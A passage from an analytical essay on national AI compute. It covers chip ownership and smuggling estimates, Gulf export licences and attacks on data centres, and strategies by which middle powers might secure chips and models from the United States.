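Private companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, and Elon Musk's xAI own much of that 24%, so sovereign actors outside China must together hold far less than 24%. Private companies also account for most of the performance in the cluster data, where their share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 because governments owned many of the early machines and companies have since outspent them.

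The organisations that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts those chips under the cloud companies. In September 2026 Epoch AI began counting chips by user as well, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The two developers show that an organisation can train leading models on machines it doesn't own. A state could do the same, but it would usually have to rent from an American company that answers to the American government.

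### Smuggled, rented and unpowered chips

Epoch AI's count of owners leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI made two separate estimates of these chips, one based on allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on sellers in China's black market. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. The combined estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

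That is enough to change China's position considerably. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Chinese companies' recorded 5% was about 1 million. Adding the median estimate gives

(1 + 0.66) / 20 ≈ 8%

Chinese companies also rent accelerators abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented machines at about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, and much of the change comes from a new model. Its study *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of chips and gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models need, was nearly the same. The study's stated confidence in its result is still only to within a factor of ten.

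Many chips that companies have bought are not yet running. Epoch AI assumes that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The other 4 million is almost four times the number that Chinese companies were recorded as owning. Delivery and installation explain some of the gap, and power shortages can add to the delay. The share not yet running is far larger for newer chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, from a venture capital firm, tracks 100,128 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 accelerators in use, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million that buyers have only announced, so less than 5% of the total was running.

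Secret clusters are harder to allow for. If an army buys Nvidia accelerators through a contractor, a count based on sales will probably include them but assign them to the wrong owner, and a count based on public reports will miss them.

### How the UAE came second in the world

Counting announced projects can greatly change a ranking. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, published by the data centre company TRG Datacenters, ranks the UAE second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, behind the United States with 39.7 million. China ranks seventh with 400,000, although it has the most clusters on the list, with 230 compared with 187 in the United States.

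The UAE cannot have had that much computing. Its 23.1 million is more than the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold to the whole world by the end of 2025. The ranking also credits the country with 6.4 GW of capacity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) gives the electricity use of all Emirati data centres in 2025 as about 3 terawatt-hours, which is an average of

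3,000 GWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 0.34 GW

or about a nineteenth of 6.4 GW. The likely explanation is a single planned campus near Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI's cluster data list at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

South Korea's fourth place in the TRG ranking, with 5.1 million, is just as fragile, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI cluster known to be operating there. A ranking that includes plans measures ambition and access to land and power, and is nearly useless for judging what a state could do with its computing this year.

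### Chips announced, licensed and delivered in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are the best test of whether states can buy finished chips, because they have money, energy and governments that can approve a site quickly. The campus planned in Abu Dhabi would reach 5 GW. Its first phase, the 1 GW Stargate UAE, is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle and others. In Saudi Arabia, Humain aims to have about 3 GW of data centres by 2030.

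| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain |
| Delivered | First batch by May 2026, number unpublished | First shipment soon after the licence, number unpublished |
| Running | First 200 MW due in 2026, progress unclear in October | Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm systems by September 2026, total size unpublished |

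The licences allow each company the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, at that time Nvidia's most advanced product, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. For Humain that is about 6% of the 600,000 chips it plans to install, a figure that Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* gives in its report of the first shipment. An OpenAI site in Texas runs about 100,000 similar chips on a little over 200 MW, or 2 kilowatts each, so G42's allowance would need

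35,000 × 2 kW = 70 MW

This is about a third of the campus's first 200 MW and 1.4% of the full 5 GW. American companies can fill some of the remaining space under their own licences, and Microsoft and Oracle already had such licences for projects in the UAE.

Deliveries to the UAE under the licences were slow to start. The country's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first one about six months after the approval, Ata reports in *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*. Humain moved faster, and by September 2026 it had opened a cloud service on Nvidia chips and had AMD systems serving customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

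Licensed chips may also never be delivered. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that Washington approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The companies had asked for 3.4 million. The approved total is more than twelve times the number approved for the two Gulf companies, though the chips are weaker. Nvidia then stopped shipping its H200 to China, and it is unclear how many of the approved chips arrived.

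### What Washington asks in return

The US Commerce Department made the Gulf approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said it would monitor compliance, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). The department has not published the details. The known concessions mostly concern China. G42 promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its Chinese holdings, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. Humain has said it will not buy from Huawei.

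The UAE also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia raised its own pledge to $1 trillion during the week of the approvals. The chips were worth only an estimated $1 billion. It is impossible to say how much of this investment the two countries promised in exchange for chips, since they also wanted arms, trade and good relations with President Trump.

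Since November 2026, a new American rule has further restricted how foreign owners can use their chips. Suppliers need a licence to send accelerators to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. Operators that already rent to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. A Gulf company that owns its accelerators outright may therefore still need American permission to serve a large Chinese customer. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly.

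### Who uses the Gulf's machines

Many of the intended users are American. Humain plans a 500 MW data centre for xAI, and Amazon is to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia accelerators in Riyadh. If Amazon installs that many, it will operate more chips in Saudi Arabia than Humain can buy under its first licence.

Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Luma AI, a Californian maker of video models, agreed to move some of its work to Saudi Arabia soon after the licences came through. This is weak evidence of independent demand, because Humain had just led a $900 million investment in Luma. Adobe's agreement to run some work on Humain's Qualcomm chips is stronger evidence, though that work is limited to captioning data for the region.

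Some Gulf-owned computing is outside the Gulf. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that serves governments and national enterprises, is putting 8,640 Nvidia accelerators in the United States and may expand to 16,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). A count would credit these chips to the UAE if it went by owner and to the United States if it went by location. Location would probably matter more in a dispute, because American courts and officials could reach the machines directly.

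### Drone strikes on data centres

In March 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, damaging the buildings and disrupting the power supply. In April the Iranian military named Stargate UAE as a target in a video, and in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could be attacked if the war resumed.

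Construction in Abu Dhabi continued. Khazna, the company building the campus, said it had already moved hundreds of pieces of equipment to the site, had suffered no delays and had kept its existing data centres running, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Khazna needs to reassure customers, and its account covers only its own sites. In September Reuters reported that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defences and duplicate power and cooling. Each site will need its own grid connection. Spreading out the chips also makes it harder to train large models, because training works best when chips are close together, but it should matter less for answering users' requests.

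Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might affect returns on a 100 MW data centre. Without the war, the UAE ranked first among ten countries. If the war delays construction by six months, adds 10% to building costs and requires annual insurance at 0.5% of the investment, the UAE's returns fall to 1.7% below those in the United States. With a year's delay, 20% higher building costs and insurance at 1%, the UAE drops to sixth, 7.8% behind the United States.

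Those insurance assumptions may be too low. The same report cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold, to 5% of the amount insured, or $5 million for $100 million of cover. An owner might insure only part of its investment, and prices may fall after a ceasefire. But if high premiums persist, private companies will be slower to put their chips in the Gulf, and the states will have to bear more of the risk.

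### Is a large holding worth having?

In *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that most governments know what their data centres are for. He names four useful goals: running a few sensitive services at home, running all of a country's AI at home, training specialised models, and training models at the frontier. Each needs different amounts of computing, chips and security. Most national projects aim for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents without a plan for any of the four, so he expects them to end up with expensive capacity and too few customers.

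Leicht allows for the more ambitious goal of exporting AI computing as some states export oil. An exporter with a large enough share could restrict supply, rescue a country that had fallen behind, or threaten to side with China. He takes 5% of world supply as a rough threshold, because a major oil power of the 2010s produced about that share of the world's oil. In 2025 he thought the UAE might reach 5% to 10% if everything went well.

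The licensed chips are nowhere near that. If a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s (a rough ratio), G42's allowance comes to

35,000 × 2.5 / 20 million ≈ 0.4%

of the computing sold by the end of 2025. Chips that American companies install in the UAE would raise the country's share, but the government could not withhold those without seizing them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects all countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have around 11% by the end of the decade. The UAE would need almost half of that to reach 5%, in competition with Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.

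The Gulf governments expect influence from a smaller share. American developers are short of power, and the UAE can plan generation, grid lines and data centres together. Once those developers depend on Emirati sites, they have a reason to lobby Washington to keep allowing chip exports to the UAE. Al Otaiba says that computing in Abu Dhabi could serve roughly half the world's population, which would also make the UAE useful to the United States for spreading American technology. The strategy is reasonable, but the UAE has given up some of its bargaining power in advance by ruling out the Chinese alternative, which it now cannot easily threaten to use. Al Otaiba told an American audience, "We are not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

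Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, warn that buying computing could deepen a country's dependence. They compare such purchases with the Middle Eastern oil concessions of the early 20th century, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to a territory's oil. The Iraq Petroleum Company had an Iraqi name, but British companies held large shares of it. In Iran, a British company calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas that helped it keep control of the terms. Even after contracts became more favourable to the producing countries in the 1970s, governments that could not check the companies' operations had little real authority. Yew and colleagues expect similar trouble when one supplier provides a country's chips, models and training for engineers, and can also cut off service.

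Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because oil companies came for something the host country already had, whereas AI companies bring the valuable part with them. This arguably leaves a buyer of chips in a weaker position than an oil state. A government that nationalised an oil field kept the oil, and the field could produce for decades. Owners replace AI servers every three to six years, so a government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips from the companies and countries the seizure had offended.

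*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring sovereignty as the share of a nation's computing that comes from sovereign sources. It draws a comparison with combat aircraft, where a country that buys its jets abroad will always rely on a foreign partner. By that standard, the Gulf's American accelerators would count for almost nothing. Yet many countries defend themselves with imported jets, and imported accelerators can be just as useful while they last. Leicht's least demanding goal, running sensitive services at home, does not depend on a share of the world market. A state that needs AI for its hospitals, power grid or tax office could meet that goal with a modest number of chips and enough spares to last through a supply interruption.

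## Cost estimates and bargaining arguments

A government that wants to train frontier models needs far more chips than one that only wants to use AI in its hospitals or tax office. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, shared by a coalition of "middle powers", which are countries with large economies but AI industries far behind those of the United States and China. No group of states has tried this, so the estimate is theoretical. It is useful mainly for working out what would have to be true for the money to be enough.

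Leicht wrote in June 2026, just after an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings. Governments allied with the United States had no say.

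### What $500 billion would pay for

| Item | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | About 3 million accelerators, drawing 5 to 6 GW | $275–300 billion |
| Political support | Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and to people who lose out | $80 billion |
| Staff | Just over 3,000 people, and the shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
| Interim computing | Rented chips and government supercomputers | $25 billion |
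| Company buyouts | About half of the middle powers' existing AI sector | $25 billion |
| Grid and power plants | New lines and generating capacity | $10 billion |
| Energy | Running costs | $3 billion |
| Foreign AI agents | American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | | $486–511 billion |

Leicht expects only the order of magnitude to be right, and some of the smaller figures fail a quick check. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year, but even the higher salary gives

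150 × $8 million × 4 = $4.8 billion

The energy figure looks too low because it covers only roughly one year at full power. Running 5.5 GW for a year takes about 48 terawatt-hours, which would cost $2.9 billion at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Correcting either figure would change the total by less than 2%.

Delay would matter more. Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months that governments wait, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June. At that rate, a coalition that decided in December would need $600 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a large data centre in Germany typically takes 42 months from approval to running chips, so one approved on the first day would run for only the last six months of the four years. Leicht would therefore start in countries that build faster and rent computing in the meantime.

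The sum, $125 billion a year, is within reach. It is less than a fifth of the $700 billion or more that Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026, and about 3% of the assets of the world's sovereign wealth funds. Leicht would let outside states contribute money in return for guaranteed access to the models, but without full voting rights. A Gulf fund could buy in on those terms.

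Getting governments to agree to spend the money is harder. Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share of such a speculative project. The European Union's current tender for up to seven large AI data centres offers at most €10 billion of public money, and every member state must consent to changes to the EU's long-term budget.

### The item that money does not secure

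The 3 million accelerators would be of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300s that the United States licensed for the Gulf. The coalition would need about 86 times as many as G42's licence allows:

3,000,000 / 35,000 ≈ 86

Paying Nvidia would be easier than getting export licences from Washington. Leicht's budget works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, and he thinks Nvidia would welcome a large new customer because it doesn't want to depend on a few buyers. But Washington can refuse the licences. It had just restricted a model because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous, so it would have little reason to help foreigners build an equivalent it could not restrict.

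More than half of the budget therefore depends on permission that cannot be bought, and without the chips the researchers would have little to do. The $3 billion for AI agents has the same weakness. Leicht says coding agents already do much of the work at leading developers, and either the American companies or their government could withhold them from a competitor.

### Why dependence gives a supplier power

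In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a small country should avoid doing too much of its trade with one great power, and he designed an index of trade concentration that became the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to networks, which they called "weaponized interdependence". A government with authority over a hub that everyone uses, such as the banking system behind dollar payments, can threaten to cut others off from it.

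Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a formal model. Countries first choose their policies, for example by subsidising domestic alternatives to foreign inputs. A dominant country, the hegemon, then threatens to withhold its inputs from foreign firms unless they do something costly. A firm gives in if this costs less than losing the inputs, so the hegemon's power is

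Power = ln V(with the inputs) − ln V(without them)

where V is the firm's profit. A firm that earns 100 with the inputs and 80 without them would accept demands costing up to 20.

How much the firm loses depends on how much of the supply the hegemon controls. If it controls a share ω of a group of foreign inputs, withholding them multiplies the effective price of the group by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

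where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. The formula then gives these price increases:

| Share the hegemon controls | Easy to replace (σ = 6) | Hard to replace (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 1.4 times | 7.9 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 19 times |
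| 99% | 2.5 times | 367 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

A hegemon's power over its customers rises steeply as it nears full control of an input's supply, so a small alternative supplier can remove much of that power. The planned gallium plant in Western Australia would meet only about a tenth of world demand, but it could greatly weaken China's ability to threaten its customers if gallium is hard to replace. On this argument, a state with limited money should pay for second sources of a few inputs before it tries to reproduce a whole supply chain.

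The same reasoning is discouraging for a buyer of accelerators. Such a buyer could turn from Nvidia to AMD or Google, but all three are subject to the US government. The main alternative outside American control is Huawei, whose production capacity was about a twentieth of Nvidia's in 2025.

The model's estimates use trade data from 2019 and put all goods and non-financial services in one group, so they do not measure power over chips. They also assume that firms have had time to find substitutes, but a sudden cut-off would hurt more. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) argues that theories of hub states' leverage neglect politics inside the targeted country. Two governments that depend equally on American chips might respond differently because one faces an election or has a powerful industry lobby.

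### The coercion shield

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in case Washington stops the sale of chips to the project. The coalition would respond by restricting its own exports of EUV machines and raw materials, and of memory chips if East Asian countries had joined.

The coalition must first control something the United States needs. ASML's machines clearly qualify, but what else the coalition would control depends on who joins. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the likely members and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would join reliably. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would lack HBM and most advanced photoresist. ASML's light sources come from its American subsidiary Cymer, so Washington could interrupt production of the machines the coalition was threatening to withhold. A US chip ban would also hurt the project immediately, whereas chipmakers could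 keep using the EUV machines they already have if the coalition withheld new ones. The coalition could act faster by withholding service and parts, but it would have to withhold them from TSMC in Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's chips are made.

The members must also act together, and the United States would have every reason to draw them away one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. His remedy is for members to commit most of their money and infrastructure irrevocably. That would make leaving expensive, but it would not bind the Dutch government, which decides on ASML's export licences and could keep granting them.

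Washington would then have to believe the threat. If it were carried out, ASML would lose some of its best customers and the Netherlands would lose much of its goodwill in Washington, so American officials might well doubt that it would happen. Leicht replies that the coalition would be asking for very little, since the United States would only have to let Nvidia make sales it already wants to make. His argument has some support, since the United States agreed to a truce soon after China tightened its controls on rare earths. But China, unlike the coalition, is a single government and does not rely on American troops for its defence.

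The United States would have reason to give way as long as

B < p × L

where B is what it gains by stopping the project, L is what it would lose if the coalition retaliated, and p is the probability it gives to that retaliation. Suppose L is 100 and p is 0.3 (invented figures). Washington would tolerate the project while B was below 30. If officials thought the project hopeless, B might be 10. If the project came close to the frontier, B might rise to 60, and the same threat would no longer be enough. Leicht sees this difficulty. The shield assumes that Americans will feel safely ahead and dismiss the project, and he expects second thoughts in Washington once it begins to succeed.

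Finally, the coalition would have to withstand retaliation outside AI. Leicht told Reed that Washington could impose tariffs on unrelated goods, stop sharing intelligence or reduce its support for Ukraine. His only solution is for the members to become more powerful in general. Brookings also expects milder measures, such as stricter conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts.

If each premise had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about a quarter of the time:

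0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

The true odds could be better because the premises support one another. A coalition that can bear retaliation is easier to hold together and more credible. Leicht himself calls the shield a highly risky bet, partly because it would use up bargaining power that members could use to gain access to American models. He also expects no government to attempt the project.

### Threatening Nvidia

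Leicht would aim the threat at Nvidia as well as the American government, hoping that the company would lobby for the licences. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) examine when a powerful state does better to threaten firms and when to threaten their government. Firms are good targets when many small ones use a technology that becomes more useful as others adopt it. Each firm that gives up the technology makes it less attractive to the rest, but ignores that effect when deciding. A government is the better target when the threat would hurt firms other than those whose behaviour needs to change, because a government can give way in one industry to protect another.

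Nvidia looks more like the second case. A shortage of EUV machines would hurt it, but the Commerce Department issues the licences. By this reasoning, the coalition would do better to threaten Washington directly, although the model describes a great power coercing a small economy and the coalition would be attempting the reverse. Leicht's version works only if Nvidia can change government policy. In 2025 the United States required a licence to export one of Nvidia's chips to China and then reversed that decision, which is consistent with such influence but does not prove it.

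### Holding a chokepoint without threatening to use it

A state could instead try to become indispensable at one step of the supply chain. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that countries concentrate investment in one or two areas where they are already strong and block foreign purchases of companies in those areas. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a British AI developer, for over $500 million as a strategic loss for Britain. But it concedes that nobody knows which companies will be as indispensable in the 2030s as ASML is now. ASML took 17 years to develop EUV, so a state that starts today must guess what the AI industry will need many years from now.

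Brookings agrees that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply things the United States cannot easily replace, but argues against using them as "instruments of pressure" because this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to let mutual dependence encourage restraint on both sides. Brookings and Leicht disagree mainly about whether Washington will hold back without an explicit threat. The June order on Anthropic's models suggests that Washington may not even consider the effect on its allies.

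Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries share the parts of AI that need scale, such as computing and large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care who runs the software. This would still cost several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes can supply only tens of billions. Brookings would fill part of the gap with government orders. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that would create

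0.01 × €2 trillion = €20 billion

of demand a year, twice the public money in the data centre tender.

Even this plan needs American chips. Noetra, the Japanese venture that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia accelerators. That is less than 1% of what Leicht's project needs, and few enough that a government could plausibly stockpile spares. Brookings suggests stockpiling them, designing simpler chips at home, and keeping freely available models as a fallback.

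### Threatening to supply China

An essay from the research organisation Forethought starts from the same dependence on American AI but advises middle powers against building their own frontier models, because catching up looks too hard. It recommends that they help the United States compete with China in return for access to American AI, and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses. The essay admits that few politicians would consider this today.

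Threatening to supply China is stronger than Leicht's threat to withhold machines, because it would do more damage to American interests. That also makes it more dangerous to the country making it, since a government that defied American export controls to supply China would risk its military alliance with the United States. The country would also need China to be a dependable partner, but Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to Reuters' *US to tell dozens of partner countries to pick sides*.

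Any bargain might also break down, because the United States could accept chips from its allies now and stop sharing its AI once it no longer needed them. Forethought proposes a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke the agreement. It is difficult to imagine an American government agreeing to this, and the need for such a drastic measure shows how hard the promise is to enforce.

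### Buying shares in AI companies

Sovereign wealth funds could avoid confrontation by buying what is for sale. In *Lead, Own, Share*, published by the research group Convergence Analysis, Matrice Jacobine (2025) proposes that they invest in computing, companies further up the supply chain and the leading AI developers. The aims include spreading the wealth AI creates and protecting public finances from sudden economic change. Small stakes suit these aims well because, if AI moves profits from a country's own firms to American ones, a fund that owns shares in the American firms recovers some of the loss.

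Such stakes do much less to secure access to AI models. Forethought suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions in AI developers in return for guarantees that they can use the models. A developer might sign such a contract, but could not honour it if its own government ordered otherwise. Anthropic's foreign customers would still have lost Fable 5 in June if their governments had owned a fifth of the company.

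### Joining Pax Silica

A state can also seek permission by aligning itself with the supplier. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) from ITIF, an American think tank. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 on the State Department's list. It reports that Taiwan takes part without having signed, which may explain the difference. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the members.

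The *Pax Silica Declaration* creates no binding duties. Its signatories say they intend to cooperate on investment security and on enforcing their rules for sensitive technology, and that they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Ten of them went a little further on 15 November 2026 with a second declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It defines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, including the means of producing them, and proposes five working groups. Neither the EU nor the Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed it.

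Membership may nevertheless come with expectations. Reuters obtained an undated draft of an American letter warning that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate concern was an AI organisation that China launched in July, which Kazakhstan had joined as well. Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a middle-power project unrelated to China. The EU and Australia, two of Leicht's three likely members, have signed the Pax Silica declaration, so Washington could use that wording to argue against his coalition. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

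The benefits of signing are similarly loose. When the UAE signed in January, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said the country would get faster treatment from CFIUS, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). But the Treasury's proposed fast track has its own tests, which signing the declaration does not satisfy. The Philippines has also signed, but the 1,620-hectare industrial hub it plans needs a separate agreement. The government had still not concluded that agreement in mid-November and faced protests over the effects on farming and fishing communities, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

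The record so far suggests that membership in Pax Silica is neither necessary nor sufficient for access. Washington licensed chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia before Pax Silica existed. Saudi Arabia, which was not on The National's June list of members, then received its first chips before the UAE, which had joined. Britain, Japan and South Korea had been members for six months when the export order cut off Fable 5.

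Clayton and colleagues offer a reason for the United States to make stronger promises. In their model, a hegemon can gain by limiting its own use of threats, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives and so remain dependent on it. A binding guarantee of access could have this effect, but a declaration that each government can ignore probably cannot.

Short of the $500 billion project, Leicht prefers to negotiate access to American models and use them well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting AI across their governments and economies. Relying on American models costs far less than owning the infrastructure, but it fails if Washington withholds the best ones, which is the case that worries Leicht most.

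### What the arguments predict

| Argument | Prediction | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model of economic coercion | States that suffer or fear a cut-off pay for alternatives, and even small ones weaken the supplier | The alternative takes decades to build, as with EUV |
| Coercion shield | Washington licenses chips for a rival project while the coalition stays united | A member accepts a separate deal, or success makes the project worth stopping |
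| Chokepoints without threats | Washington spares countries whose products it needs | It acts for domestic reasons without considering them |
| Threat to supply China | Washington offers allies better access to AI | It retaliates, or China restricts its models too |
| Shares in AI companies | Owners share in the profits and keep access | A government order overrides the company's promise |
| Pax Silica | Members get chips and approvals sooner than other states | Washington decides case by case |

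The MATCH Act may soon test some of these predictions, because the Netherlands holds the strongest chokepoint of any middle power. The Dutch government has so far opposed the bill without publicly threatening to withhold machines from American fabs. If Congress drops the restrictions on allied companies, quiet mutual dependence will look more effective than Leicht supposes. If the bill passes with those restrictions and the Dutch comply, it will be harder to believe they would stop ASML's exports for the sake of a shared AI project.
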